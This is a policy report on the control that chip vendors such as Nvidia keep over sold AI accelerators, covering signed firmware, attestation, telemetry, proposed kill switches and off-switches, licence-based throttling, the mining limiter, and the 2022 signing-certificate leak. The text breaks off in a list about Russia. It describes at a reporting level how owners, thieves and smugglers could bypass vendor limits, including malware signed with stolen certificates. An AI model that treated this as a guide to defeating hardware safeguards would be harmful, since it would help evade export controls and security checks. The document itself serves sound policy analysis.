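# The control chip vendors keep over AI accelerators after selling them

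## What a chip vendor can still control after the sale

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed for video games. Nvidia, AMD and a few other companies design and sell accelerators. This report calls them vendors, to distinguish them from the factories that make the chips and the cloud companies that run them. After the sale, the buyer owns the hardware but still depends on the vendor for software, fixes, repairs and replacements. Some of these dependencies give the vendor residual control, which is any power it keeps after the sale to learn what a chip is doing or to change what it can do.

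Vendor control over sold chips became a public issue in the summer of 2025. Some American policymakers and commentators had suggested that exported chips should carry a kill switch, a mechanism that lets someone other than the owner stop a chip remotely at will. Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (means of access that are hidden or lack the owner's consent) in its H20 chip. Nvidia rejected both in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as Export Compliance Daily reported on 7 August 2025 in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*.

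### From the vendor to the company that rents the chip

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays other companies to make them. The annual filing bound with its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as producers of its silicon wafers, and contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) as assemblers and testers of the finished products. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so a chip often passes through at least one other company before it reaches the one that will run it.

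Suppose Dell puts an accelerator in a server and sells the server to CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI accelerators). SemiAnalysis' *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro* names CoreWeave among Dell's customers. The largest cloud companies often get their servers differently. Amazon and Google design much of their own server hardware and hire contract manufacturers to build it, according to *How it works* (2025), an account of that supply chain from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. These companies do the work that Dell does for CoreWeave, but any Nvidia chips in their servers still come from Nvidia.

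CoreWeave now owns the accelerator, but not necessarily the building that houses it. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave had 43 data centers at the end of 2025, leases or licenses its existing space, and does not control the operation of those facilities. Depending on the lease, the landlord may control even the generators and fuel tanks, so in a power cut CoreWeave could have to wait for the landlord as well as the utility.

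The people who use the chip work for another company. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI has committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, and Meta up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. An OpenAI engineer can therefore use Nvidia's software to train a model on a chip that CoreWeave owns and keeps in a landlord's building.

That software is Nvidia's main continuing link to the chip. Programmers use the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's development platform, and some customers also pay for licences to other products such as NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a suite for building and running AI applications. CoreWeave cannot easily switch away from Nvidia, because its current customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs and it runs no others. Its three largest suppliers accounted for 90% of its purchases in 2023 and 60% in 2025, so it has more choice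 of supplier, but those contracts still require Nvidia GPUs. It also has no long-term contracts that guarantee supply, so a supplier that has filled a purchase order owes it no further deliveries.

### Firmware, drivers and the vendor's signature

Two layers of software sit between a user's program and an accelerator's circuits. Programs use the chip through the driver, which runs on the host computer, the server that contains the accelerator. Firmware runs on the chip itself and starts and manages it. Without working firmware, the accelerator is unusable.

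The vendor signs its firmware with a key, a secret number that only the vendor holds, and the chip rejects firmware from anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center accelerator. The manufacturer fuses keys onto the GPU, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts. The owner can unplug, resell or destroy an H100, but ordinarily cannot replace its firmware with their own.

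Telemetry consists of measurements that a machine sends to a remote service. Nvidia (2026) says its monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, collects data that includes each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and error events, along with data on the network and the versions of the surrounding software. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* distinguishes a description of each machine, which the program collects once or when something changes, from measurements that it takes repeatedly.

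Attestation covers only which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The chip signs a statement of both, which can be checked remotely. A dishonest owner could alter telemetry as it passes through the host computer, which the owner controls, but would find it much harder to forge a statement signed with the chip's own key. Ansari still sees a substantial gap between the attestation that cloud companies use commercially and a version that would withstand attack by a state with the chip in its laboratory.

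### Four powers

Residual control covers four powers, which differ in how much harm they do and how quickly.

- To monitor is to learn something about a chip after the sale: which one it is, where it is, how hard it is working.
- To slow down is to leave the chip running below the speed its owner paid for.
- To disable is to stop it. A kill switch is the most direct form.
- To withhold is to stop supplying something the owner needs, such as updates, software licences, repairs or new chips.

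Monitoring is already in commercial use. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the program so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for American export-control audits. Slowing chips down appears mostly in proposals. Ansari describes one from the think tank RAND in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its computing performance when a licence expired, which in practice would differ little from disabling it.

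A vendor needs no special mechanism inside the chip to withhold something. Of the things it can withhold, new chips fit the definition of residual control least well, because refusing to sell more accelerators doesn't change the ones already sold. They still belong on the list because a data center's owner needs replacements for chips that fail, and an owner that expects to buy again has a reason to do what the vendor asks in the meantime.

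Withholding a service can also disable a chip, if the chip is designed to stop working when it gets no answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes accelerators with built-in rules. In one design, a chip would contact a trusted server, called a "landmark", to prove that it was in a permitted place, and would enter a restricted mode if it could not. Whoever ran the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. The proposal includes two partial remedies, which are to make the messages anonymous, so that the landmark cannot tell which chip to ignore, or to have the chip trust landmarks belonging to several states.

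### Four tests

Much of the argument about these powers mixes up products, prototypes and ideas on paper. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Does the mechanism exist in chips now in use?
2. Can the vendor use it without the owner's cooperation?
3. Does it need a network connection?
4. Has anyone ever used it?

Ansari gives the most systematic account of which controls exist. He sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI computing on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. The H100 already has signed firmware and attestation. Hardware off-switches and remote disablement still require research and development, and he calls remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not accept it. The "currently deployable" grade covers working prototypes as well as products on sale, so a mechanism with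 that grade may not be in any chip sold today. Ansari also rates only what engineers have publicly documented, so his list cannot include a mechanism that a vendor has hidden.

Some vendor controls depend more on the owner's cooperation than others. Nvidia first presented its monitoring software as optional and unable to change a GPU's configuration, and still describes it as read-only, with source code that customers can inspect. Neoclouds outside the United States will now be required to install it, but a commercial requirement doesn't physically prevent an owner from removing the program. If an owner did, the vendor would have to respond by withholding something else. In its August 2025 post, Nvidia treated the user's consent as the limit on vendor control. It defended monitoring and patching done with the user's "knowledge and consent" and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping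 a remote control for the parking brake.

Whether a control needs a network connection matters because an owner can disconnect the chip. Disconnecting it keeps telemetry from reaching the vendor and stop commands from reaching the chip. But some proposed mechanisms would work without a connection, so going offline would not protect an owner from them.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. By August the government had granted some licences, under which Nvidia earned about $60 million. Chinese buyers did lose access to new chips, but the US government made that decision, and Nvidia lost money as a result. The episode is not evidence that anyone has remotely switched off a chip after it was sold.

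### A data center with the cable cut

Suppose a vendor has sold 10,000 current accelerators to a company abroad, and the two then have a dispute. The buyer cuts the data center's internet link, bars the vendor's engineers from the site and keeps training a model. The vendor wants the training to stop.

Monitoring fails as soon as the machines lose their network connection. The vendor can tell that 10,000 machines have stopped reporting, but can't easily tell whether the cause is a severed cable, a power failure or a cancelled contract. It no longer knows how busy the chips are or, after a while, whether they are still in the same building.

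The vendor also cannot slow or stop the chips by command, for a related reason. It could write and sign firmware that throttled them, and the chips would presumably accept the signature. But without a connection to the chips, the vendor would need someone to carry the file into the building and install it, and the only people inside work for the owner.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip unless permission keeps arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. Thousands of small security circuits would sit across the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic. A circuit generates a nonce, a number used only once, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever grants permission. That party uses a secret key to produce a licence valid only for that nonce. The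 circuit checks the licence and adds to its stored allowance of use, and the logic stops when the allowance runs out.

Cutting the cable would hurt the owner of such chips. If each licence allowed 30 days of use and the last one arrived the day before the quarrel, the data center would have 29 days left. The owner could still send the nonces out and bring licences back on a memory stick, so the scheme does not strictly need a network, but it does need the vendor, or whoever else holds the key, to keep issuing licences. The 10,000 accelerators in the story are current chips and lack this kind of switch, which Ansari's rating puts in the research stage. The vendor cannot add the circuits to chips it has already shipped.

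The vendor's remaining option is to withhold updates, repairs and replacements. It can do this immediately, without a connection to the chips or the consent of anyone at the site. The owner will be worse off as parts fail and software ages, but the training run won't stop right away and will probably continue for a good while. Other parties may be able to stop work at the site faster than the vendor can. CoreWeave lists a landlord's decision to terminate a contract or shut down a facility among the risks to its business, and a utility can stop any accelerator by cutting the power.

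All this assumes that the owner knows everything the chips contain. A timer or trigger hidden in the firmware before delivery would work without a network connection or the owner's cooperation, and an owner who cannot read the firmware would have trouble ruling one out.

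## What signing the firmware and drivers lets a vendor do

An accelerator runs only firmware that its vendor has signed, so the vendor alone decides which firmware it can run. But in a data center, the vendor normally depends on the chip's owner to install new firmware.

### How a current data-center GPU starts

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, the vendor's secret signing key and a public key that lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. An H100 can therefore verify Nvidia's firmware without containing the signing key, so a laboratory would not find that key by taking the chip apart.

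The chip must still verify that a public key is Nvidia's, since anyone can generate a key pair. Nvidia's documentation for BlueField, a family of processors for data-center networks, describes one solution. Fuses on the chip hold a hash (a short fingerprint) of the correct public key. At each start, code in read-only memory checks the public key against that fingerprint before using it to check anything else. The company's GPUs use their fused keys in a similar way. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes an on-chip "root of trust", the component on which all later checks rely.

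The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the generation after it. Both start in roughly the same way, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU, the FSP, starts from read-only memory. It does not wait for the host computer.
2. The driver on the host waits until the FSP has finished its own checks. It then sends the FSP the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
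3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that piece of firmware.
4. That firmware checks and loads a larger program, the resource manager, which runs on another small processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP).
5. The driver can now give the GPU work.

If a signature check fails, the sequence stops and the GPU can't be used. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset.

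The GSP performs setup and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host's main processor, as Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains. Its firmware comes in the same package as the driver and is stored on the host's disk, not permanently on the chip. The host loads a copy onto the GPU when the GPU starts. Owners normally get new GSP firmware when they install a new driver, and keep the old firmware until then.

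A device may reject old firmware even if its signature is valid. Old versions are useful to attackers because the vendor signed them and their flaws are publicly known. Nertney and Mandakolathur count installing them, a "rollback" attack, among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing mode should resist. (This mode hides a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.) In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia tells users of its secure modes that once a Hopper server board has firmware 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier isn't supported. "Not supported" could mean that the board rejects the older file, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong. Either way, an owner who dislikes a new version is less free to return to an old one.

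The driver is different because the host's operating system checks its signature, and the owner runs the host. An owner with enough skill can change the signature rules or use another driver. Volunteers have written one for Linux, called Nouveau, but it still relies on Nvidia's firmware. On two older generations of consumer cards, Nouveau can run without the GSP firmware but needs it to raise clock speeds. From the RTX 40 series onward, it needs the firmware to run at all, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

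AMD's accelerators work in broadly the same way. A security processor on the chip validates AMD's firmware and loads it for the chip's other parts. AMD publishes the source code for more of its host software than Nvidia does, so an owner can inspect and change more of it. The owner still can't sign firmware.

Outsiders can find out only part of what the signed firmware does. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the H100's security system from the outside. Nvidia has published the source code of the driver's kernel part, but the GPU's firmware and much of the CUDA software remain closed. The researchers recorded the traffic between driver and chip and decoded 1,588 types of command. They also read every position in the 16-megabyte window through which the host accesses the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the positions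 returned a value and 80% returned an error, and Nvidia has published no guide to what the registers mean. They could work out the main components and most of the order in which they start, but not how some of the handoffs inside the chip work. An owner is in much the same position, and can confirm that the firmware came from Nvidia but cannot rule out that it contains something unwelcome.

### Who installs the update

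Since the GSP firmware handles power management and clock speeds, Nvidia could write a version that kept the clock low, or one that never finished starting the GPU. Nvidia is not known to have done either to a data-center GPU.

Some changes don't need new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes settings called "knobs", which software can change through the FSP. Each has a value for the current session and a stored value for later sessions. Examples include error correction, confidential computing and the links between GPUs. None of these is an off switch, and a command to change one would still have to reach the chip through the owner's equipment.

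A vendor can push an update if it can start the installation itself on a machine that someone else owns. Otherwise, it publishes the update and waits for the owner to download it. Firmware that throttles the chip would be close to a kill switch if the vendor could push it, but otherwise the owner could simply not install it.

The vendor of a data-center GPU normally has to wait for the operator to install new firmware. The firmware arrives either with a driver or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur call this controller "extremely powerful". It has its own network connection, and a technician who logs in can update a GPU's firmware or cut the server's power without touching the main operating system. But the technician works for the operator, and a careful operator keeps the management network off the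 internet. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring program that Nvidia will require of foreign neoclouds, doesn't let Nvidia install firmware itself as long as the program stays read-only.

If a vendor hid a 30% slowdown in a driver release and it began immediately, it would affect few of a neocloud's 10,000 GPUs. A sensible operator would install the release on a few servers first, run the usual benchmarks, notice the drop and keep the old version everywhere else. But if the vendor delayed the slowdown by three months, or tied it to some trigger, the release could pass the test and spread to the whole fleet.

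How close a vendor can come to pushing updates, rather than waiting for owners to install them, also depends on the owners' habits. If a company's servers install every new release automatically, the vendor can come close to pushing updates without any special access. Otherwise the vendor has to wait, but perhaps not for long, since most owners eventually update to get security fixes and support for new software.

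Sometimes another company delivers a vendor's driver updates. In March 2021, a test version of Nvidia's consumer driver reached users through Microsoft's early-access Windows Insider program, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. That release accidentally undid the best-documented attempt by a GPU vendor to slow its own chips.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

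In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted. A card mines Ethereum by guessing repeatedly at a mathematical puzzle, and its hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for one new card, the RTX 3060, would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. The announcement did not name the attributes. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners.

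The limiter cut the RTX 3060's hash rate by about as much as Nvidia had promised. Notebookcheck put the rate at 25 MH/s with the limiter and between 45 and 50 MH/s without it, a reduction of 44% to 50%.

Nvidia tried to make its mining limiter hard to remove. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes the company's description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its startup firmware). Signature checks on the driver and BIOS were supposed to stop miners from editing out the limiter.

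Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows Insiders. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, noticed that it let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the signature checks didn't block the driver because Nvidia had made and signed it.

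Nvidia withdrew the file but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected Windows miners to be able to use it indefinitely. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so Nvidia's mistake gave miners their first driver without it.

Some of the limiter survived. The faulty driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Another check still worked, which looked at the width of the card's connection to the computer. (Mining rigs often attach many cards through narrow connections, while a gaming PC gives its one card a wide one.)

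The limiter made mining less profitable but did not prevent it. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. At the list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days. At half the hash rate, it would take more than 130 days, and longer still after electricity costs, which would not necessarily fall by half.

Nvidia kept the policy despite the leak. In May 2021 it extended the limiter to newly manufactured RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Nvidia's Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Buyers could identify the new cards by their "Lite Hash Rate" label, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

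Nvidia's driver 522.25 reportedly removed the hashrate limiter from RTX 30-series LHR GPUs in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) relied on a single user's test, in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s, double its usual rate. The release notes did not mention the change. By then, some mining programs could already get around the limiter.

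The limiter slowed cards that Nvidia sold, and it needed no network connection and no consent beyond the purchase. But Nvidia had announced it and it applied from the day of sale, so it is not an example of a vendor slowing a chip that somebody already owned. The 2022 release comes closer. If the report is right, an ordinary driver update sped up cards that people had owned for a year or more, and Nvidia didn't tell them. An update could presumably slow cards in the same way.

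A similar limiter for AI would be harder to design because AI training takes many forms, while Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Customers usually buy data-center accelerators for AI, so a vendor that wanted to stop only certain training runs would also have to tell them apart from the permitted ones.

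### Counters and limits already in data-center chips

The H100 already measures much of what a limiter would need. Ansari, citing RAND's work, notes that its counters track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic to the host and to other GPUs. Engineers use these counters to diagnose slow programs. A governance scheme could reuse them, with added logic to enforce a maximum, and this would be the cheapest way to meter a chip's work. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering.

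A GPU's performance counters can reveal a lot about the program it is running, so Nvidia turns them off when the GPU runs fully in confidential mode. Engineers who need the counters can use a separate development mode. A customer can therefore remove one source of information for metering by running the GPU fully in confidential mode.

Data-center GPUs also have ordinary controls for slowing them down. Nvidia documents these in the manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver. Three of them matter most here:

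- The power limit caps how many watts the GPU may draw. The value must lie between a minimum and a maximum that the tool reports.
- Clock locking holds the processor within a chosen range of frequencies. The setting disappears when the machine reboots or the driver reloads.
- Compute mode determines whether programs can use the GPU for computation at all, and whether they can share it. On Linux it returns to the default after a reboot.

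All three require root access, or full administrator rights on the host. Nvidia's *Device Commands* states that the company's management library returns a "no permission" error to anyone else who tries to change them. In practice, the people who can slow or block a data-center GPU with a documented command work for its owner or for the cloud company that operates it. Nvidia would also need an administrator's account on the host to use these commands.

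The firmware presumably enforces the minimum and maximum power limits an administrator can set, so the vendor could narrow that range with a new version. If the maximum fell from 700 watts to 350, an administrator could not use nvidia-smi to raise it again. Reinstalling the older firmware might restore the old maximum, unless the chip blocked the downgrade.

### What a thief could do with a signing key

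This control depends on the vendor keeping its signing keys secret. Nvidia lost control of two of its keys in 2022, though apparently not the ones that matter most for its accelerators.

On 24 February 2022 an extortion group called LAPSUS$ claimed to have had administrator access to Nvidia systems for about a week and to have copied a terabyte of data. The data supposedly included driver source code, firmware, hardware schematics and "everything about Falcon", a security technology inside Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia confirmed that it had lost employee passwords and some proprietary information, but did not confirm the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The group also released a tool that it said would bypass the mining limiter without changing the card's firmware. It then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source.

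LAPSUS$ leaked two code-signing certificates that Windows used to recognise Nvidia's software. A certificate ties a public key to a company's name and is not itself secret. The leak was dangerous because people who downloaded it could sign files with the certificates, which means they also had the matching private keys. The GPUs use different keys to check firmware, and LAPSUS$ is not reported to have obtained those.

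The leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. Windows makes an exception for old drivers so that a computer doesn't stop working when a driver's certificate expires. For certificates issued before 29 July 2015, it didn't require a timestamp proving that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. One of Nvidia's certificates was issued two days before that date. The signed files included Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and programs for controlling a computer remotely, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022).

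The thieves could sign files as Nvidia, but this gave them no access to anyone's computer. An attacker still had to get a file onto the machine and run it, and antivirus software could still recognise it as malicious. The signature helped only with getting Windows to load the file as a driver, which has access to the most sensitive parts of the system. An attacker who got that far on a GPU server would probably have the administrator rights needed to lower the GPUs' clock speeds or power limits without altering the firmware.

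Nvidia depended on other companies to end the abuse. The authority that issued a certificate has to revoke it, and each computer then has to receive the revocation, typically through a Windows update. ThreatDown warned at the time that Microsoft might hesitate to block the certificates, because doing so could also block legitimate Nvidia drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* notes that at least one of the certificates was later revoked.

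Theft of the key that signs GPU firmware would be more serious. The thief could write firmware that slowed a GPU, stopped it or spied on its work, and any chip that trusted the key would accept it. But the key wouldn't show the thief where the chips are or open a connection to them. Like a vendor that can't push updates, the thief would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, but no owner would knowingly download the thief's version. Attestation might also expose the firmware. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier compares fingerprints of a GPU's firmware with reference values from Nvidia, and firmware that Nvidia never released should not match.

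An owner who obtained the key would have no trouble getting firmware onto the chips. A state with 10,000 accelerators in its own building could sign its own firmware, install it and remove any limits Nvidia had set in software. Nvidia could not easily undo this. It can ask for a Windows certificate to be revoked, but it can't rewrite fuses in chips it has already sold. Those chips would keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key unless the designers had included spare keys and a way to retire the old one, and even then the owner could refuse any update that retired it.

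## What stops working if a vendor withdraws licences, updates or repairs

Even an owner who had stolen Nvidia's firmware key would depend on the company for software licences, new drivers, repairs and replacement chips. Losing a licence can stop some uses of a GPU within a day, while a lack of spare parts might take years to have an effect.

### Licences that software enforces

Cloud companies often divide one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several of these machines share one GPU, and each machine normally needs a licence to do so.

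In version 16 of Nvidia's virtual GPU software, an administrator installs a file that connects the virtual machine to a licence server, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. When the virtual machine starts, it borrows one licence from the pool that the customer has paid for, and it returns the licence when it shuts down.

A virtual machine without a licence starts at full speed. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows down programs that use CUDA. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working, so AI programs that rely on it can no longer use the GPU.

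Nvidia sells a version for AI work, vGPU for Compute, as part of its AI Enterprise suite. The stages differ slightly, according to Nvidia's *Licensing*:

| Situation | Time at full speed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine starts without a licence | 20 minutes | Computing performance falls to an idle level |
| A licensed virtual machine loses contact with the licence server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades until the machine gets its licence back |

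In both cases, full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence.

Nvidia can already slow down a customer's GPU by declining to renew a licence. This licence resembles the operating licences that researchers have proposed for future accelerators, except that software enforces it instead of the chip. A skilled owner could try to remove the software check, since it runs on the owner's machines.

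Cutting the internet connection would not necessarily trigger the slowdown. Customers can use a licence server in Nvidia's cloud or run their own from a ready-made virtual machine that Nvidia supplies. A customer with its own server can also change the seven-day grace period. Nvidia would presumably have to wait until the licences on that server expired.

Withdrawing support for a licence server is much less disruptive than withdrawing the licences. On 31 July 2023, Nvidia ended security updates, downloads and technical help for an older type of licence server. Servers customers had already installed kept working in read-only mode.

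Most large AI training doesn't need a vGPU licence because it uses whole GPUs rather than splitting them. Rafay, a company that sells software for running GPU clouds, says ordinary CUDA programs work without an AI Enterprise licence on "bare metal", meaning a server without a virtual-machine layer. Customers need a licence for some of Nvidia's packaged AI software and for support with guaranteed service levels. Some H100 models come with a five-year subscription to AI Enterprise, after which their owners have to renew it.

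Professional 3D graphics are an exception, because Nvidia's software checks for a licence even when the user has a whole physical GPU. For everyday PC applications on a whole GPU, Nvidia requires a licence but enforces this only through the contract.

Companies that rent out fractions of a GPU are much more exposed than companies that train large models. In August 2023, Tencent Cloud stopped selling two types of virtual machine because the Nvidia licence they relied on was no longer available, and it recommended other GPU machines to its customers (*Discontinuing the vGPU-based GN7 GPU Computing Instance Specifications*, Tencent Cloud, 2024).

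From 2023, Intel sold some server processors with circuits, for tasks such as encryption and compression, that stayed off until the customer paid for them. The customer then received a signed file, which the processor checked and stored. An owner can't get around this by editing a driver, because the processor does the checking. But after a one-time purchase, the feature stays on without further permission from Intel. Nvidia's vGPU licence is easier for an owner to attack, but also for the vendor to withdraw.

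### Limits that only a contract enforces

Nvidia's GeForce cards are consumer products that cost far less than its data-center accelerators. Since late 2017, Nvidia's licence has prohibited customers from using GeForce drivers in data centers. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on a forum run by the cloud company Lambda, says the original clause applied to drivers released after 30 November 2017. The clause made an exception for blockchain processing and did not define "datacenter". Customers who kept an older driver could keep the older terms.

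The driver licence that Nvidia issued in February 2025 keeps the ban and omits the blockchain exception. Other terms apply to data-center GPUs too:

- Customers may use the driver only with Nvidia's chips, and may not run Nvidia's firmware on anything else.
- They may not reverse-engineer the closed parts of the software or bypass its technical limits, which would include a licence check.
- They may not use the software for commercial hosting unless the agreement expressly allows it.
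- They must give Nvidia the information it reasonably requests to check that they are complying.
- They must obey American export controls and sanctions.

Read literally, the hosting clause covers much of a neocloud's business. Neoclouds presumably have separate permission from Nvidia, which Nvidia could also withdraw.

CUDA has its own licence, which bars customers from decompiling or disassembling the code that Nvidia's CUDA tools produce to translate it for another company's chips. Customers can still rewrite their original program for an AMD accelerator, but that takes more work. Because the restriction makes switching harder, customers have more to lose if Nvidia withholds other licences, updates or repairs.

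Nvidia's driver licence ends automatically and without notice if the customer breaks any of its terms. It also ends if the customer takes legal action against Nvidia over the software. The customer must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. But the agreement provides no mechanism for disabling the driver, so a GeForce card used in a data center in breach of the licence will normally keep working.

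Nvidia therefore has to discover the breach and then act on it. It can demand information, go to arbitration or ask a court for an injunction to protect its intellectual property. It can also refuse further sales, which is cheaper.

If a neocloud in Singapore rents out servers full of GeForce cards, it has to advertise them to find customers. Nvidia would probably notice, and a letter mentioning the neocloud's next order of accelerators might be enough to make it stop. A state laboratory with smuggled H100s may well have lost its licence already by breaking export rules, but it doesn't advertise, it can ignore a Californian arbitrator, and it wasn't going to get more chips from Nvidia anyway.

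Nvidia might also try to withdraw the licence from a customer who had done nothing wrong, since the agreement describes the licence as "revocable". The customer would have grounds to object, because the clause on termination by Nvidia covers only breaches and legal action. The dispute could take a long time, and the driver would keep running in the meantime.

### Updates, repairs and the next order

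Under the same agreement, Nvidia has no duty to support its driver unless it has signed a separate support contract. It can choose whether to publish security fixes.

Security fixes matter more to a cloud company than to a laboratory that trains its own models on an isolated network. The cloud company runs programs written by strangers, and one of those programs might exploit a known flaw to reach another customer's data. The laboratory has fewer attackers to worry about and could keep using old software for longer.

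Fixes also matter for reliability. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta training job in which a firmware bug made storage drives stop accepting new data. If a similar bug appeared in an Nvidia GPU's signed firmware, an owner without Nvidia's help could avoid the trigger or go back to an older version, but couldn't write a fix that the chip would accept.

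A vendor can't easily keep public updates from one customer. Nvidia's drivers are ordinary downloads, so an owner in a blocked country can get a copy through a friend or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. A vendor can much more easily withhold help from its engineers.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) illustrates the value of that help. Lablup, a Korean company that makes GPU management software, studied a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s that trained a language model in 2025. Some of the first failures occurred because Triton, a tool for writing GPU programs, didn't yet support the new version of CUDA. Later, a storage bottleneck appeared when the cluster was running about 60 servers. Tests on two to four servers had missed it. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean office, diagnosed it together, and Lablup doubts that any one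 of them could have isolated the cause alone. Without Nvidia's help, an owner would probably still solve many such problems, but more slowly. Losing that help would matter most with new chips and new kinds of model, when few outsiders have experience.

To discourage smuggling, Nvidia told the Financial Times that data centers need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products, and that building one from smuggled parts is "a losing proposition". The newspaper estimated that Chinese distributors had nevertheless sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months.

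Some of those buyers can get repairs elsewhere. About a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia accelerators by July 2025, mostly H100s that American rules barred from the country, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* reports that one of them serviced up to 500 chips a month and had 256 servers for testing them. These companies can replace a broken component without Nvidia's signing key, but they need a source of parts.

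For a company that wants to keep growing, being able to buy more chips may matter more than repairs. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly drew up a "white list" of Asian companies that could buy its AI chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, more than half of its earlier customers, particularly neoclouds, were removed from the list after failing the first review. They can reapply after making changes. Their existing GPUs weren't affected, but needing approval to buy more gave them a strong reason to do what Nvidia asked.

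Nvidia can also attach conditions to partner status, its endorsement of a cloud company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (November 2026), Nvidia made joining its monitoring program a condition of becoming an official cloud partner in the region.

A vendor's threat to withhold future sales is weaker if the customer expects to buy from someone else. Gao (2026) reports in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that Chinese companies have been turning to domestic suppliers. Each time Nvidia makes this threat, it also gives other customers a reason to look for an alternative.

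### What Nvidia withdrew from Russia

Russia is the best-documented case of Nvidia cutting off an entire country. The company withdrew in stages after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022:

- It stopped selling hardware in Russia on 4 March, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha.
- In July it stopped selling and renewing licences for the software that Russian companies used for cloud gaming.
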